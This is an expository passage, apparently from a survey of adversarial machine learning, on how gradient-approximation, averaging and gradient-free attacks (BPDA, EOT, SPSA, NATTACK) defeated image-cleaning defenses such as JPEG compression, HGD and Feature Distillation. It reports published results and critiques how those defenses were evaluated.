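The attacker runs the real cleaning step on the forward pass and uses the stand-in only on the backward pass, when computing derivatives. The method is named "backward pass differentiable approximation" for this substitution. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library of attacks, implements it with a module that wraps a defense and computes the same output, but takes its derivative from another function.

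If the attacker replaced g with the identity on both the forward and backward passes, the cleaning step would disappear. The attacker would then compute the gradient of f at x, which is the oblivious attack that these defenses had already withstood. BPDA with the identity instead evaluates the classifier's gradient at g(x). The points x and g(x) can be far apart, since 3-bit rounding can change a pixel value by much more than the attacker is allowed to.

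For thermometer encoding, running the stand-in forward would feed the classifier fractions such as 0.56, although it was trained only on zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions, rather than only backward, made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains that the original transformation must stay in the forward pass to give true loss values. Without them, the attacker cannot tell whether an image fools the defended system.

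### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random cleaning steps, but its inventors developed it for cameras. An adversarial image often stops working when somebody photographs it from a new angle or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore looked for images that would work on average over a whole range of random transformations. They maximized

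E_t[ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_t[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, P is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen wrong label, and d measures the visible difference from the original image. The constant λ sets how heavily the attack penalizes visible changes.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested expectation over transformation, an attack that averages gradients over random transformations, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The transformations were random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's target label for 96.4% of new random transformations of an image. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, which the classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

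A random cleaning step puts an attacker in much the same position as an unknown camera angle. If g_r is the cleaning step with random values r, the attacker wants to raise the average loss, and the gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E_r[ L(f(g_r(x)), y) ] = E_r[ ∇ₓ L(f(g_r(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(g_rᵢ(x)), y)

The last expression approximates the full average with the average of n independent draws. The part of the gradient that the draws share remains, while the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ten draws reduce the random part to about 32% of its size in a single draw, and forty reduce it to about 16%. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough to attack a defense that randomly switches off neurons.

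The attacker should make new random draws at every step. The original test of a defense that randomly resizes and pads images used an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to those patterns. The attacker should also average the gradients before each step. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original evaluation of one defense instead averaged the final perturbations from several separate attacks. If each attack fails because its gradients are unstable, averaging the perturbations is unlikely to produce one that works.

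EOT alone cannot recover a useful gradient through a step function such as rounding, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients only for sufficiently smooth functions. Suppose a defense adds random noise to a pixel and then rounds it. Brightening the pixel raises the average output smoothly, because the pixel becomes more likely to round up. But the derivative is zero on each run, so averaging any number of runs still gives zero. If a cleaning step is both random and non-differentiable, the attack therefore needs to apply BPDA on each run and then average the resulting gradients.

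### The combined attack

For total-variation minimization or quilting, each step of a combined BPDA and EOT attack goes as follows:

1. Make n new random draws and run the real cleaning step with each on the current image xₜ, giving the cleaned images z₁ to zₙ.
2. Run the classifier on every cleaned image and compute the gradient of its loss at that image.
3. Multiply each gradient by the transposed Jacobian of the stand-in h. With the identity, this leaves it unchanged.
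4. Average the n results.
5. Adjust the uncleaned image xₜ in the direction of the average and project it back into the allowance.

With PGD, the whole step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/n) Σᵢ J_h(xₜ)ᵀ ∇_z L(f(zᵢ), y) ) ), where zᵢ = g_rᵢ(xₜ)

The gradient estimate also works in other attacks. Athalye and colleagues used it in PGD when limiting the change to each pixel, and in a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack when limiting the Euclidean distance from the original image. The attacker then tests the finished image on new random draws, because success on the draws used to create it is weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

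Averaging strengthened the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on ME-Net, a later defense that, like total-variation minimization, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. On CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255, BPDA with the identity reduced one version's accuracy to 35%. Averaging over 40 random masks at each step reduced it to 15%.

Each attack step needs n runs of the cleaning process and n forward and backward passes through the classifier, so the attack takes a lot of computing time. Another version of ME-Net takes about a second to clean one image. At that rate, 200 attack steps with 40 masks each would take more than two hours of cleaning per image, if run one after another.

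### When the approximation is poor

The argument for using the identity depends on the cleaned image staying close to the original, and a defender can deliberately break that assumption. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposes a cleaning step that makes an attack-like change to every image. In the paper's tests, accuracy under BPDA with the identity rose as that change grew. Larger changes may protect the classifier better, or they may make the identity a worse approximation, and the accuracy figures from that attack can't distinguish between these explanations.

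Approximating a cleaning step with the identity can also work when the step's output is not close to its input. Tramèr and colleagues examined the ME-Net version that they had reduced to 15% accuracy. Its reconstruction hardly changed the masked image, but the masked image was not close to the original. They then approximated only the reconstruction and backpropagated exactly through the random mask, and this attack did slightly worse. The classifier without any cleaning kept at least 10% accuracy under their attacks, so a better gradient for the cleaning step was unlikely to lower the 15% by much.

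A more elaborate stand-in doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* on BaRT, a defense that applies a random sequence of image transformations. The attack in the original BaRT paper trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and backpropagated through these networks. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and compared several ways of getting the gradient. All the attacks used PGD with EOT, 40 steps and ε = 16/255. The figures are accuracies in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

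| Source of the gradient | Differentiable transformations only | Full defense |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Mostly trained imitations | 65.3 | 52.3 |
| Identity | 41.3 | 36.5 |
| Exact | 26.1 | not available |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | not applicable | 25.2 |

The trained imitations made the defense look far stronger than it was. When the defense used only differentiable transformations, attacks using the imitations left accuracy 39 points higher than attacks using exact gradients, and attacks using the identity left it 15 points higher. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that BPDA is unreliable for image transformations and recommend that random defenses use only differentiable transformations. Their evidence counts mainly against the trained imitations, since the identity is also a form of BPDA and produced a considerably stronger attack.

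They suggest several reasons for the failure. Each output pixel in the imitation networks could depend only on inputs within about 11 pixels of it, but cropping a 224-by-224 image can move pixels much further. A network that cannot reproduce this movement assigns the gradient to the wrong part of the image. Training may also have produced poor imitations even of transformations the networks could in principle have copied. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already altered.

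Chaining makes all of these errors worse. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of successive operations, so one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the entire sequence. As a rough illustration, suppose each stand-in's error turns the gradient in a random direction, so that its cosine similarity with the correct gradient is 0.8. In a high-dimensional space, the similarity after five such errors is about 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Bengio and colleagues described the same problem when they warned that the straight-through estimator may have the wrong sign after several layers.

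BPDA also had limited success (45%) against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues had shown that the network could produce adversarial images, which a perfect search for the closest image would leave unchanged. But the defense's actual search was imperfect and did not reliably preserve them.

High variance causes difficulty even when every derivative is exact. For a smooth, convex problem, Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result that the error after T steps is of order

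1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures how much the gradient estimate varies between draws. Averaging n draws divides σ by √n, which makes the second term σ/√(nT). Halving that term takes four times as many draws in total, however the attacker divides them between steps and averaging. An attack on a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests why an attack with too few steps or draws can stop well short of what is possible.

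Their experiments support this. On a defense that applies differentiable random transformations, an ordinary EOT attack reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%. They then switched to a loss with less variable gradients, gave more weight to the gradient through the network's shortcut connections, and added momentum. Accuracy fell to 6.3%. Neither attack had to replace any transformation with a differentiable approximation, so the gap of more than 64 points came entirely from how well each attack handled the randomness.

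## Results of the approximated-gradient attacks

Attackers were approximating the gradients of cleaning steps before the technique was named BPDA. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) placed a smooth approximation of JPEG compression in front of an ImageNet classifier and ran ordinary gradient attacks on the two together. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to reduce the defenses of Guo and colleagues to 0% accuracy, and attackers broke pixel deflection soon after. The results for two later JPEG-based defenses are harder to interpret.

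### A smooth imitation of JPEG

Most of JPEG is already differentiable. The color conversion and the cosine transform are linear, and shrinking the color channels just averages squares of four values. Only the rounding of the pattern weights blocks the gradient. Shin and Song replaced it with

r(w) = ⌊w⌉ + (w − ⌊w⌉)³

where w is a weight after division by its step size and ⌊w⌉ is the nearest whole number. The result is never more than 0.125 away from true rounding. Its slope is 3(w − ⌊w⌉)², which is zero at a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two of them.

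The cubic formula probably suits JPEG better than the identity, whose slope is 1 everywhere. Dividing by a step size of 50 turns a weight of 5 into 0.1, where the cubic's slope is 0.03, and a weight of 20 into 0.4, where the slope is 0.48. The first weight has to grow by 20 before it rounds differently, and the second only by 5. The cubic formula therefore gives the attack a larger gradient for the weight that is closer to changing, while the identity gives both weights the same slope.

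Shin and Song used the imitation of JPEG on both the forward and backward passes, then tested the finished images on a real JPEG encoder. Replacing the cleaning step on both passes had failed completely against PixelDefend, but this imitation is so close to real JPEG that the classifier receives nearly the same image. Sitawarin and colleagues later used the same formula for JPEG and for reduced color precision, again on both passes.

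The attack's images worked mainly at the compression quality they were computed for. Shin and Song attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps of iterative FGSM. With ε = 3, an untargeted attack computed for quality 50 left 0.6% accuracy at that quality but 45.9% at quality 25. An attack that did not account for JPEG was slightly more effective at quality 25, leaving 44.2%. A defender could therefore have gained some protection by keeping the quality setting secret.

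To get around this, Shin and Song combined the gradients from four versions of the system, with JPEG at qualities 25, 50 and 75 and with no JPEG. In the untargeted attack, each version's gradient has the weight

1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is that version's loss. The version with the lowest loss, which the attack is furthest from fooling, gets the most weight.

They also ran targeted attacks with ε = 7. These are the percentages of images that received the attacker's chosen label:

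| Attack computed on | Tested without JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| All four versions | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

The abstract's claim of "up to 691×" greater success compares the 69.1% in the last column with the 0.1% at the top of it. That 0.1% is a single image out of 1,000, so one more lucky image would have halved the ratio. At quality 75 the ratio is only about 9. Raising ε to 9 increased the combined attack's success at quality 25 to 82.9%, yet the ratio fell to 276, because the attack that ignored JPEG now succeeded on three images. The success rates are much better evidence than the ratio. (The text gives the 82.9% as 89.2%, apparently by mistake.)

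JPEG kept more accuracy when the attacker could change each value by only 1/255. At quality 25, accuracy was 60.2% on ordinary images, 27.9% under the combined attack and 12.9% under the attack built for that quality. Ten steps is short for an attack, and a longer one might have lowered accuracy further.

### The five transformations of Guo and colleagues

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images, each with a random wrong label as its target. They first reproduced the original finding that the strongest transformation kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01. Then they attacked the whole system, using EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods together for total-variation minimization and quilting.

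At the same dissimilarity of 0.01, every image received its assigned wrong label, and accuracy with the strongest defense in place fell to 0%. The paper's summary table lists this budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.005, or about 1.3 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The randomness that Guo and colleagues had called "particularly crucial" did not protect against the attack. They had made their main comparisons at a dissimilarity six times as large, and their best defenses had appeared effective even at that level.

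The 0% result applies only to the transformations without the adversarially trained classifiers that Guo and colleagues had also tried with them. For combinations of transformations, Athalye and colleagues relied on a finding by He and colleagues that an ensemble of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. After corresponding with the designers, Athalye and colleagues also note that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process.

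Athalye and colleagues report one result for the strongest defense instead of a separate score for each transformation. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) supplies most of the missing scores. Liu and colleagues ran the published BPDA code for 100 steps against Inception v3, using 100 images that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy was 0% with each of bit-depth reduction, total-variation minimization, quilting and JPEG at quality 75. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, so they had a reason to want these scores low, but they had no reason to tune the attack code in its inventors' favor.

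### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and co-workers proposed another defense for ImageNet, which enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that Inception v3 had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

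An attacker does not have to try all 12,528 combinations of size and position. Neighboring sizes and positions produce similar images, so a perturbation that works on many of them tends to work on the rest. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with ε of about 8/255 to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, and made the classifier assign the target label to every image. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten random runs.

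### Pixel deflection

Athalye and Carlini attacked pixel deflection using the code that Prakash and colleagues had released. They ran PGD with ε = 4 and used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the pixel replacement step. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the targeted attack succeeded on 97% of images.

They counted a targeted attack as successful only if at least nine of ten random runs gave the target label. Under this strict rule, an image that gave the target label on half of all runs would pass about 1% of the time, and one that gave it on 90% of runs about 74% of the time. Any image that passes would also defeat the stronger version of the defense, in which Prakash and colleagues took a majority vote over ten runs.

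Athalye and Carlini describe their bound as stricter than those in the original papers. That is debatable for pixel deflection, because the bound comes to about 0.03 for a typical image on the measure Prakash and colleagues used, which is within the range they tested. The budgets were therefore similar, but the new attack took the deflection into account, and accuracy fell from between 82% and 98% to zero.

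### SHIELD against a better-informed attacker

SHIELD combines random JPEG compression with a majority vote of four networks. Neither step has a useful gradient, so Cornelius and colleagues, most of whom had worked on SHIELD, replaced the compression with Shin and Song's smooth JPEG and the vote with the average of the networks' class scores. SHIELD compresses each block of the image at a quality chosen randomly from four, so they compressed the whole image at each quality and averaged over those as well. Each gradient therefore came from 16 combinations of network and quality.

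They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 16, always aiming for the label that the network under attack considered least likely. They left out the accidental cropping in SHIELD's original evaluation code. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the attacker knew:

| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| Neither the weights nor knowledge of the defense | 38.1% |
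| Knowledge of the defense, but no weights | 21.4% |
| Knowledge of the defense and one network's weights | 20.3% |
| Knowledge of the defense and all four networks' weights | 1.7% |

The defender lost almost 17 points when the attacker knew only about the compression, even though the attacker had to train substitute networks. Giving the attacker one network's weights as well increased the loss only a little, probably because the other three networks could still outvote that one.

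Targeted attacks succeeded less often, with a fully informed attacker getting the chosen label on 64.3% of images. Cornelius and colleagues suspected that SHIELD's four networks were too alike because all had started from the same trained ResNet-50 v2. When they trained four networks from scratch instead, the average cosine similarity between their weights fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and targeted success fell to 48.9%. Accuracy was still only 2.2%, so using more varied networks mostly changed which wrong label the images received.

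Part of that remaining resistance may be due to the attack's small number of steps. It used 20, which is few for an approximate gradient averaged over 16 combinations, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 in their attacks. Cornelius and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds on SHIELD's robustness.

### Feature Distillation and its 60%

Liu and colleagues made the strongest claim of resistance to BPDA for any of these cleaning steps. Their method, Feature Distillation, is JPEG with a different table of step sizes. The standard table uses large steps for fine patterns and small steps for broad ones, to suit human vision. They found that adversarial perturbations are spread fairly evenly over all 64 patterns, so the small steps let much of the perturbation through. They set the step size to 20 for the 15 patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs and to 30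 for the others.

They chose these step sizes so that rounding would remove the perturbation. If an attacker changes every pixel value in an 8-by-8 block by at most ε, no pattern's weight can change by more than 8ε. When the step size is above 16ε, this change is less than half a step, so a weight that starts exactly on a multiple of the step size rounds back to its original value. For ε = 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, the step size has to exceed about 20.

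An ordinary photograph's weights don't start as multiples of the step size, so a small change can still make some of them round to a different multiple. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a two-pass version, in which the camera rounds the weights with the new table before an attacker can alter the image, and the defender rounds them again on arrival. The one-pass version rounds only on arrival. Against six attacks that didn't take the cleaning into account, average accuracy on MobileNet was 91% with two passes and 56% with one.

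The two-pass argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so the defense should also protect against BPDA as long as the perturbation is small enough and is added after the first rounding, apart from small errors when the decoder rounds pixel values. But that protection is narrow, because at ε = 4 the step size would have to exceed 64, more than twice the largest one used.

Liu and colleagues ran BPDA only on the one-pass version, where this argument does not apply. They also tried doubling and tripling its step sizes. These are the percent accuracies from the same test that reduced the older transformations to 0%:

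| Cleaning step | Ordinary images | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74 | 0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68 | 34 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61 | 45 |
| Feature Distillation, standard steps | 77 | 10 |
| Feature Distillation, doubled steps | 76 | 42 |
| Feature Distillation, tripled steps | 74 | 60 |

Feature Distillation clearly does better than plain JPEG here, with higher accuracy under attack and less damage to ordinary images. However, the abstract's claim is overstated because it pairs the 60% with an accuracy loss of about 1%. The 60% came from tripling the steps, which lowered accuracy on ordinary images by four points. The version that lost one point kept only 10% accuracy under attack. With 100 attacked images, the 60% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is "not completely immune" to BPDA.

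To support the JPEG figures, they cite *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018), in which Shaham, Garritano and colleagues found that JPEG tended to do better than the other filters they tried, such as low-pass filtering and wavelet approximation. Outperforming those filters doesn't make JPEG hard to beat. The paper also derives an attack that confines the perturbation to a chosen set of patterns, such as low-frequency ones, which is an obvious approach to try against a defense that mostly removes fine detail.

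The BPDA test was probably too weak. Accuracy under it was 34% with JPEG at quality 20, whereas Shin and Song's attack, which used a differentiable approximation of JPEG, had left only 12.9% at quality 25 with a change of 1/255. The comparison is rough, because the networks and images differed and Liu and colleagues don't give a perturbation bound for their BPDA test. The identity function also approximates coarser rounding less well, so part of the accuracy gained from larger rounding steps may come from a weaker attack.

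In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, another team, Zhang and Gao (2021), ran a longer BPDA attack of 1,000 steps on Inception v4. Accuracy was 2% with Feature Distillation, 1% with JPEG at quality 75 and 0% with total-variation minimization. The 2% should be compared with the earlier 60% only if they tripled the step sizes, and with the earlier 10% if they used the standard ones. Either way, a defense whose accuracy falls this low under a longer attack has little robustness of its own.

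Zhang and Gao report 60% for their own defense, which again redesigns the JPEG table, skips the color conversion and combines several classifiers retrained on compressed and noisy images. Like the 60% for Feature Distillation, this figure comes from the defense's designers and deserves caution until someone else has attacked the defense.

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) tried to make BPDA's identity approximation inaccurate by moving the cleaned image far from the original. They combined Feature Distillation with either random resizing and padding or a random distortion that drops and shifts pixels. They report that 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT produced the target label on fewer than 7% of images.

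The attacker in that test knew the defense completely but still used an approximation that the defense was designed to spoil. A serious attacker would first look for a better approximation, perhaps one that accounts for the shifted pixels, and Qiu and colleagues invite others to design such attacks. They also tested only targeted attacks, assuming that untargeted ones "can be mitigated in the same way". SHIELD is a counterexample, because when Cornelius and colleagues attacked it without using its weights, they never got the target label but still reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 21.4%.

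## Attacks with exact gradients and with no gradients

Some attacks don't need BPDA's approximation of the missing derivative. If the cleaning step is differentiable, an attacker can use the exact gradient of the whole system, as two teams did against HGD in 2018. If the cleaning step has no useful derivative, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the defended classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of an image.

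### Ordinary PGD on the denoiser

Athalye and Carlini attacked HGD using the code and trained networks its designers had released. They treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and ran unmodified PGD on it with ε = 4. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the targeted attack produced the chosen label every time. In the original tests, the logit-guided denoiser had kept 75.2% accuracy at the same ε, the smaller of the two pixel bounds tested.

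In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Jonathan Uesato and three colleagues at DeepMind got the same result with half the perturbation limit. At ε = 2, HGD kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images computed on the classifier alone, but its accuracy fell to 0% against PGD on the full system.

The chain rule shows what the original attacks had left out. HGD subtracts an estimated perturbation D(x) from the image, so the Jacobian of its cleaning step is the identity minus the Jacobian of D:

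∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = (I − J_D(x))ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = x − D(x)

The original attacks omitted J_D, which describes how the denoiser's correction changes with the image. They also computed the classifier's gradient at the uncleaned image x instead of at the cleaned image z. They therefore produced the kind of perturbations that the denoiser had learned to subtract.

HGD's gradient was available and useful to an attacker, so the defense was not a case of shattered gradients. Liao and colleagues had not used that gradient to attack HGD in their tests.

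Athalye and Carlini attacked HGD with plain PGD, but later papers can give the impression that the attack was BPDA. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses their defended model and lists a 100% success rate against it in a column headed "BPDA". The heading is probably just a label for white-box attacks in general.

### Estimating a slope from pairs of images

For defenses without a usable gradient, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method that James Spall published in 1992. They minimized J(x), the defended classifier's raw score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier is wrong when J(x) is negative.

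Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw n random directions v₁ to vₙ. Every entry of each direction is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, run the whole defended classifier on xₜ + δvᵢ and xₜ − δvᵢ, where δ is a small fixed distance.
3. Turn each pair of scores into a gradient estimate:

   ĝᵢ = [ J(xₜ + δvᵢ) − J(xₜ − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ

4. Average the n estimates and move the image against the average.
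5. Project the result back into the allowance.

(The published formula multiplies by the reciprocal of each entry of vᵢ, which is the same thing when the entries are ±1.)

It may seem strange that shifting every pixel at once can give the slope for each one separately. Suppose J is a weighted sum with weights aₖ. The difference between the two scores is then 2δ times the sum of all the aⱼvⱼ, and entry k of the estimate works out as

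aₖ + Σ_{j≠k} aⱼ vⱼ vₖ

The first term is the slope for pixel value k. The rest is noise from the other pixel values, and it averages to zero because vⱼvₖ is equally likely to be −1 or +1.

With 150,528 equal weights and 4,096 pairs, this noise has a standard deviation about six times the slope in each entry, so the estimate has the right sign for only about 57% of pixel values. That can be enough, as it can with a rough stand-in. An attack that moves every value in the direction of the estimated sign would still get about 13% of the effect of the exact gradient.

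An earlier attack called ZOO instead shifts one pixel value at a time. Its estimates are less noisy, but Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *GenAttack* that a full gradient for a 299-by-299 color image takes two evaluations per value, or 536,406 in total. In practice, ZOO updates only some of the values at each step.

Using pairs of opposite shifts matters more than the choice of random directions. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports that paired attacks with δ = 0.01 succeeded every time, whether the random entries were ±1, Gaussian or uniform. An SPSA attack that compared each shifted image with the unshifted one succeeded only 9.88% of the time at the same δ. The likely reason is that curvature in the score adds an extra change in both directions, which cancels within a pair but distorts a one-sided comparison. The one-sided attack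 succeeded 99.89% of the time with δ = 0.0001, but rounding would usually erase so small a shift.

### What the pairs measure on a staircase

SPSA compares outputs over a distance of 2δ, which can include a jump even where the derivative is zero.

With the 3-bit quantizer, whose steps are 1/7 wide, and δ = 0.01, a pixel value in a random position has a 14% chance of lying within 0.01 of a jump. If it does, its two shifted copies round to different levels, and the measured slope is (1/7) ÷ 0.02, or about 7.1. Otherwise the measured slope is zero. The average is 0.14 × 7.1 ≈ 1, the same slope that BPDA uses for every pixel when it approximates the quantizer with the identity. Across a pair of full images, about 21,000 of the 150,528 values round differently, so the classifier's score usually changes too.

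For a single pixel, the paired difference is exactly the derivative of a smoothed staircase, whose height at x is the original staircase's average height between x − δ and x + δ. SPSA therefore estimates a nonzero derivative, whereas EOT alone gives zero because it averages derivatives taken on the original staircase's flat steps.

An attacker can even use SPSA to find which pixels are worth changing, because a paired difference is nonzero only where a jump is within reach. The identity can't be used this way because it treats all pixels alike. However, the SPSA estimate also contains noise from all the other pixels.

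The argument only works if δ is large enough. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* gives δ as 0.01 without a scale. Torchattacks, a software library with its own version of the attack, uses the same default with an ε of 8/255, which suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, δ is about 2.5 gray levels. This is slightly more than the two levels by which the attacker may change a pixel, but only the finished image has to respect that bound. Random shifts of this size typically move one of JPEG's brightness weights by a little under 2. At quality 75, that is enough for a fair number of the weights on coarse ripples to round differently between the two images. The weights on the finest ripples rarely do, because their rounding steps are larger.

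### Results on ImageNet

Uesato and colleagues tested each ImageNet defense on 1,000 random images with ε = 2. They first repeated an attack like the one in the original paper and then attacked the whole system, for at most 100 steps. The attack stopped early only when the wrong label led by 5 points in the raw scores, so its images ended well past the boundary between classes.

| Defense | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Attack on the whole system | Accuracy |
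|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Gradient descent over random resizings | Under 1% |
| HGD | 75% | PGD | 0% |

Only the JPEG result comes from SPSA. The paper's summary labels that row "Non-differentiability" and credits the defense to Guo and colleagues, but Uesato and colleagues ran the attack only on JPEG, one of the five transformations. They chose it as a particularly clear example and argued that the same reasoning applies to the other four, which they did not test.

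JPEG starts at only 15% accuracy because the transfer attack was already fairly strong. The attack ran PGD on the undefended network until the network was confidently wrong, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. With JPEG compression, the network classified 15% of the images correctly. JPEG had looked much better against DeepFool because DeepFool's images were barely misclassified.

Against random resizing, the attack sampled new resizings at each step and followed the exact gradient through them, which is EOT. The 36% came from the designers' own attack on 21 fixed combinations of size and position. The text gives the final accuracy as 1%.

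SPSA also worked on PixelDefend, the CIFAR10 defense with vanishing gradients, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 10% at ε = 8. Uesato and colleagues attacked only 100 images because of the computation required, and they caution that a search using more computation might have fooled the defense on more of them.

The amount of computation required explains this. The main experiments used a batch size of 8,192. The documentation of the *attacks module* in CleverHans, a library that includes the attack, defines batch size as the number of images evaluated for each update. By that definition, 100 steps take up to 819,200 runs of the defended classifier for a single image, compared with 100 forward and backward passes for PGD. If the batch size counts directions, as in the paper's pseudocode, the total is twice as high. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps, but even those can take tens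 of thousands of runs.

(In the GitHub issue *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, a user reports that the public code scaled its slopes wrongly by a factor of 100. The error does little harm, because the optimizer that takes the steps, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the gradient.)

### Obscurity

Why did the same defense score 75% in one test and 0% in another? Uesato and colleagues separate two quantities. The adversarial risk of a defended classifier is its average loss when every image receives the worst change allowed:

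R = E[ max L(f(g(x′)), y) ], taken over all x′ within ε of x

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because it would mean searching every possible change. A test instead runs some attack A, which returns one changed image A(x), and measures

R_A = E[ L(f(g(A(x))), y) ]

They call the difference, R − R_A, the system's obscurity to that attack. It can't be negative, since no attack does more damage than the worst change. A high score under attack A can therefore mean either that few adversarial images exist or that A failed to find them.

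Testing on more images doesn't show whether a defense is robust or the attack was weak. In ordinary machine learning, the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the true average, and a larger set makes it more accurate. A weak attack biases the measured adversarial risk downward, and a larger set makes that measurement more precise without reducing the bias.

The risk measured with any attack is a lower limit on the true risk, so a stronger attack gives a tighter limit. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, HGD's risk was 25% under the transfer attack and 100% under PGD. Risk can't exceed 100%, so HGD's true risk on the test images was 100%. Its obscurity to the transfer attack, the gap between the true risk and the measured one, was therefore 75 percentage points. For random resizing the gap was at least 35 points, and for JPEG it was 15.

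HGD, the only defense in the table that is both deterministic and differentiable, has the largest gap. Obscurity is thus broader than shattered gradients, and it is always relative to a particular attack. HGD is obscure to attacks on the bare classifier but not to PGD on the full system.

Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attack comes close to finding its true risk, and they argue that designers should aim for transparency. A transparent model may still be easy to fool, but its designers can find that out before anyone relies on it. It is also easier to improve by adversarial training, which needs a fast way to produce attack images.

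### Other searches without gradients

GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, uses no gradients. It keeps a population of six candidate perturbations and scores each by how highly the classifier rates the attacker's chosen label relative to other labels. It carries the best candidate over unchanged, then makes the rest by mixing the pixel changes of high-scoring candidates and adding random mutations. On 100 ImageNet images, it produced the chosen label for 95% with bit-depth reduction in place and for 89% with JPEG at quality 75. Successful attacks took a median of 16,301 evaluations against bit-depth reduction and 23,822 against JPEG.

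Those attacks allowed much larger pixel changes than the ones above, up to about 13 levels for bit-depth reduction and 38 for JPEG. They show that a search without gradients can get past both cleaning steps, but not that small changes are enough. Alzantot and colleagues tested against total-variation minimization only on CIFAR10 because the cleaning was too slow. They averaged 32 random runs for each candidate and reached 70% success.

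They also state that attacks based on estimated gradients can't be applied directly to non-differentiable cleaning steps. SPSA's result on JPEG contradicts this as a general rule. Their evidence was that ZOO succeeded on 8% of images with bit-depth reduction and 0% with JPEG. ZOO is badly suited to the task because it estimates gradients by shifting one value slightly, which usually changes nothing after rounding. But in the same paper it succeeded on only 18% of images when Inception v3 had no defense, so much of its failure was not due to the cleaning.

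Li and colleagues provide the widest comparison. Their attack, NATTACK, searches for a whole region of adversarial images. It draws 300 random low-resolution patterns around a central one, enlarges them to full size, runs the defended classifier on each resulting image, and moves the center toward the patterns that did the most damage. It repeats this up to 600 times. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on ImageNet, beside two older attacks that estimate gradients from outputs:

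| Defense | White-box | NATTACK | Query-limited attack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.1 |
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 66.5 | 38.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 100 | 96.5 | 45.9 | 6.7 |
| Pixel deflection | 97 | 100 | 8.5 | not listed |
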